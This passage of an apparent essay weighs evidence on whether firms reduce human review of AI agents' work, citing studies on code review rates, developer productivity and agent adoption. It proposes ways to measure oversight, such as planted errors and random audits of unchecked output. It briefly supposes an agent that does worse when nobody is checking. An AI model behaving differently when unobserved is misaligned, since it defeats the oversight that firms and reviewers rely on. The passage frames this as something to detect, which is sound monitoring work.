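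*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it.

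The review rate fell below 30% for contributors who ran fleets of agents, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written pull requests. About 30 points of the roughly 50-point gap between these contributors and everyone else therefore existed before they had the agents. People who already worked with little review may be the most likely to run many agents at once.

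### Where human work still limits the gains

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. All three are academic economists, but they relied partly on internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells a coding agent.

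| Stage of production | Output after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions that people can install, rose by only 30%. The economists explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's work. If code and human effort matter equally at one stage, and we set both at 1 to begin with, the output of that stage is:

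(0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by about 21%. Even unlimited code could raise it by only 26%, because the human part of the work limits output, as in the earlier Amdahl calculation.

This gives companies a reason to remove reviewers, but besides reviewing code, developers also have to test a program, improve it and work out what customers want. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in how much people used new apps. A company that dropped code review might therefore produce more software without any increase in use.

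Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate the effect of the most independent agents on releases, because those agents can't release software directly. With those agents excluded, commits rose by about 140% and releases by 30%. That difference still shows a large bottleneck, but the study didn't test what would happen if companies let agents release software by themselves.

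Company-wide profits have not followed the spread of agents either. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people for McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on adopting AI. Among organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Only 37% of respondents said that AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before.

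The survey measured how widely firms use agents, so a firm that approves every action its agents take could still count as scaling them. Among respondents, 6% credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and described its value as significant. Their organisations were more likely than others to have decided when an AI system's output needs a human check. This suggests that oversight and profit can go together, but there were only 92 such respondents, and successful companies may simply be better organised. These companies have also in effect decided when output doesn't need a check, so they may review less overall.

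### Data on costly errors

The disagreement between Gwern and his critics depends on how human review changes with how serious an error would be, and none of these studies tracks that. A fall in the average review rate could mean that firms are dropping checks everywhere, or that they are saving reviewers' time for the work where mistakes matter most. More detailed records would distinguish the two.

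| What researchers could measure | Demand pushes people out even where errors are costly | Costly errors keep people involved |
|---|---|---|
| Review of payments, medical decisions and security changes | Falls about as fast as review of routine work | Stays high while routine review falls |
| Share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch | Falls as the volume of high-risk work grows | Holds steady |
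| Firms that pay for the damage their agents do | Drop review about as often as firms that don't | Keep review more often |
| A firm's behaviour after a serious error | Soon returns to less review | Keeps the extra checks |

The planted errors matter because a firm can report that people reviewed every payment even if they approved each one after two seconds. Comparing firms by how much of the damage they are liable for would help show why they drop review. If only firms that escape liability drop it, liability law could solve much of the problem. If firms that bear the full loss also drop it, they may have found that review isn't worth its cost, or competition may have pushed them into a mistake.

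A firm could find out which by later reviewing a random sample of its agents' unchecked work. Suppose a lawyer found errors in 0.1% of the contracts she checked from an agent, and the firm then let 100,000 more through without review. If the error rate stayed the same, the firm should expect to find about two errors in an audit of 2,000. Finding 12 would be strong evidence that the agent does worse when nobody is checking. At $5 a contract, the audit would cost $10,000, compared with $500,000 for reviewing them all.
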